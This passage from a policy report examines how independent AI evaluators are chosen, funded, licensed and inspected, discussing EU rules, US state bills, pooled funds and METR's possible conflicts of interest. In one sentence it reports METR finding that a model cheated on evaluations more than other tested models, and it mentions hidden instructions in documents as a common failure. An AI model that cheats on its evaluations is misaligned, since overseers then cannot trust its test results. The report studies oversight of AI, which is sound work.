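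The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. A firm must not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee must not depend on the result. The platform has to publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information first. This makes it harder for the platform to hide a bad report, which AI developers can often do.

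The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "notified bodies", the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems before sale. Article 31 requires them to be independent of both the system's provider and the provider's competitors, which closes one of the gaps in AEF-1. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. But the provider generally chooses and pays the notified body, as in other client-pays models. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, providers check their own systems without a notified body.

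Article 45 is unusual because it also addresses withheld data. A notified body must tell other notified bodies which certificates it has refused or withdrawn, and must share relevant information about negative results with those that assess similar systems. A provider that fails with one body would therefore struggle to hide the failure from the next. However, the information goes only to other certifiers, who must keep it confidential, so another developer whose system has the same flaw may never be warned.

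These independence rules do not cover evaluators of the most advanced general-purpose models. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate such models and lets the EU's AI Office run its own evaluations, including through independent experts. The AI Office has held a workshop on outside evaluators' qualifications and independence, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

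Whether separating testing from sales reduces hoarding depends on which sales are banned. A rule like the one for platform auditors only stops a firm from selling to the company it tests, so the firm could still use its findings to sell guardrails to everyone else. If the firm couldn't sell any protection, it would gain little from attacks only it knows about, because it would have no guardrail to improve. But such a ban would also remove income that may pay for the search for attacks, as in the worked example about secrecy.

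### Who chooses the evaluator?

Governments can limit who may evaluate an AI system by licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs). Kalkar and colleagues list where the main American laws and bills stood in October 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets evaluators apply to a state agency for designation as IVOs; no developer has to use one |
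| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Starts a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful |
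| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence that the state can revoke if an IVO loses its independence |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Would have licensed IVOs audit frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Would require very large frontier developers to have an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months |

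Licensing can exclude evaluators who are incompetent or obviously tied to a developer, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed evaluator. Illinois requires auditors to be financially independent of frontier companies. Officials will have to decide how that requirement applies to an auditor paid by the developer it audits.

Two of the measures could weaken evaluators' incentives to be honest. Connecticut lets verified companies use their verification as evidence in civil cases, which makes a favourable assessment worth more to the client. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. The federal draft would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Immunity might attract evaluators to a risky business, but fear of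 lawsuits probably helps keep auditors honest.

Gujarat took the choice of evaluator away from the client, and Senator Franken proposed something similar for credit ratings. Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI because evaluators specialise. METR, Goodfire and Transluce are doing different jobs at OpenAI, and a random draw could send an interpretability company to check a monitoring system. A public body could instead draw from a list of evaluators qualified for each kind of test. Developers would still want to screen people for security, and they could use this to reject harsh evaluators unless those evaluators could appeal to an outside body.

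Brundage and colleagues propose standardised terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. These terms could, for example, require a developer to disclose every evaluator it had approached and every evaluation it had ended early. Developers could still choose their evaluator, but the disclosures would reveal any shopping.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who decides whether it gets access again. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of another invitation after a mild report and a 60% chance after a harsh one, and each invitation is worth $1 million to its research. A harsh report would then cost it $300,000 on average, even if it never charges a fee. A contract that guarantees access for several years would remove most of this pressure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which studies international testing programmes, recommends written,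 multi-year access terms and model access that doesn't depend on the programme's leading member. It assessed Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents against these conditions. Kenya had access only through the exercise, and the public record did not show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

### What IVOs would have to report

Most of the IVO measures are about who may judge an AI system, and licensing alone would leave hoarding as it is. Kalkar and colleagues do propose what IVOs should share, in a design with five levels of access:

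1. The company under assessment and the body that oversees IVOs get the full report.
2. People who settle disputes get the parts relevant to their case.
3. Developers and the companies that use their models each get the findings about their own system.
4. Certifiers, standards bodies and policymakers get anonymous, combined information, including common kinds of failure.
5. The public gets a statement of the result, what the evaluation covered and its limits.

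The fourth level would make some failure data available beyond the client, and an IVO could not keep that data for its own product. But the listed recipients do not include rival developers, and combined information may be too vague to reveal a particular flaw. If it lists "hidden instructions in documents" as a common failure, another developer learns what to test for but not which instruction works. A staged warning scheme would still have to provide those details.

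The design is also meant to keep developers from benefiting by withholding evidence. The IVO would record its plan before testing, and an arbitration authority would make binding decisions about disputed access. If evidence were still missing, "insufficient evidence" would be a valid verdict, so a developer that refused to hand over its monitoring logs would not get the assurance it wanted.

All four authors list affiliations with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and either Humane Intelligence or Civitaas Insights, so they may gain from a larger market for independent evaluation. But their criticism of current laws does not obviously serve only that interest. They argue that lawmakers focus too much on catastrophic risks at a few frontier companies and neglect the banks, hospitals and agencies that use AI, where most everyday failures happen. These organizations are also the most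 likely customers for guardrails, so the commercial motive to keep failure data private may be strongest where those laws apply least.

### Pooling the money

In a pooled system, developers jointly pay for evaluations and a third party decides which evaluators receive the money. The article in Tech Policy Press suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start such a pool, called the AI Assessment Fund, and provide its initial capital. The Forum could act quickly, but its members are the companies being assessed, so an independent administrator would have to take over awarding the grants.

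The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would put accreditation and funding in one organisation. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a fund for IVOs, with an administrator and a protected reserve. If a company disputed a finding, the administrator would choose another IVO to review it with money from the reserve, so the original evaluator would not have to pay to defend an unpopular result.

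Paying evaluators from a pooled fund weakens each developer's influence but doesn't eliminate it. If six developers contribute equally, one that leaves takes a sixth of the money, whereas an evaluator with a single client loses everything when that client leaves. If the law makes contributions compulsory, developers can't withdraw them. The six could still press together for lenient evaluations, particularly of a practice they all share. A small levy on companies that use AI would bring in contributors who want accurate reports.

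Evaluators disagree about whether developers should pay them. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should get fair pay, as they do in more established industries. That is reasonable, because free evaluations limit the field to people with generous donors. A pooled fund can pay full fees without letting the client set them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds that no evaluator should rely on one dominant funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on its board.

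A pooled fund could reduce hoarding more directly than most independence rules because it can make publication a condition of payment. In the worked example, an evaluator free to choose would publish a failure for any payment over $50,000. A fund could buy the release of 20 such failures for a little over $1 million, or less if it had commissioned the search and owned the results. If the fund paid only for tests and let the evaluator keep the records, the evaluator could still build a private collection of failures.

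### Nonprofits that take no fees

A nonprofit can refuse all money from developers, as METR has. Its public list of supporters includes The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street (METR), but doesn't give the amounts. Critics argue that METR is less independent than it appears.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No". Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to METR's free tokens, because tokens are the main product that AI companies sell and METR's may be worth millions of dollars.

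The essay also traces money from the charity Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, through a RAND programme to a $10 million grant for METR. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. SE Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof. If RAND chose METR on its own, the investors had little influence over the grant, but the connection matters much more if the investors can affect whether the grant continues.

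Bak-Coleman judges METR by a test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published every detail of a conflict. He suggests imagining the same links between oil companies, their investors' charities and pollution evaluators. The comparison is a fair way to notice ties that insiders take for granted, but it is less useful for deciding how much a particular tie affects a report, since a former colleague on the team and a donor two grants away count equally in a diagram of connections.

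Some of METR's results have been unwelcome to the companies it depends on for access. For example, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested the same way. Such results are evidence against strong bias, but METR might still soften its tone in close cases. Outsiders could judge this better if they knew the value of the tokens and the size of each large donation. SE Gyges's remaining objections would apply even if METR had no conflicts: METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, which is too few to watch a company of thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

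A nonprofit evaluator has no profit motive to keep failure data private, but the developer can still withhold data. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that could accelerate other developers. Ding's model of warnings that speed up rivals shows why this concern can be legitimate. Readers still have to trust METR's account of how the redacted evidence supports its conclusions.

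An evaluator that gets no money from a developer can still share control over the wording of its report with that developer. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay, relying mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. In its letter, published two weeks later, the Evaluator Forum asked for full editorial control.

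### Who checks the evaluator's work?

Nobody can fully insulate evaluators from their clients, so someone has to check the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of how good the audits are.

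AI evaluations suit spot checks in one respect, because the evaluator can save every transcript. Suppose an evaluator wrongly labels 5% of its transcripts as harmless. An inspector who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The inspector could also rerun a few tests if the developer has kept the old version of the model. Gujarat's agencies had to send people to the plants, but an inspector of AI evaluations could do much of this work remotely on a secure computer.

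Inspection is the only one of these remedies that could uncover hoarding directly. An inspector with the complete log could compare what the evaluator found with what it reported to clients, other developers and the public. To ensure the log is complete, the testing software should create it automatically. The inspector should also have access to product teams' attack collections as well as finished reports, because a firm could otherwise move its best discoveries to its guardrail business and show the inspector only the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions escrow, in which a third party holds an evaluator's notes, as one way to handle sensitive records. Escrow would also stop a developer from insisting that the evaluator destroy the notes before anyone could check them.

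Inspectors need a legal right to the records, which independence from the company doesn't give them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Office of the Auditor General examined an algorithm that the state's unemployment agency used. The agency relied on a private contractor, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data, and did not give the auditors credible, complete and timely records. This impeded later audits, even though the auditors worked for the state and the contractor was not their client.
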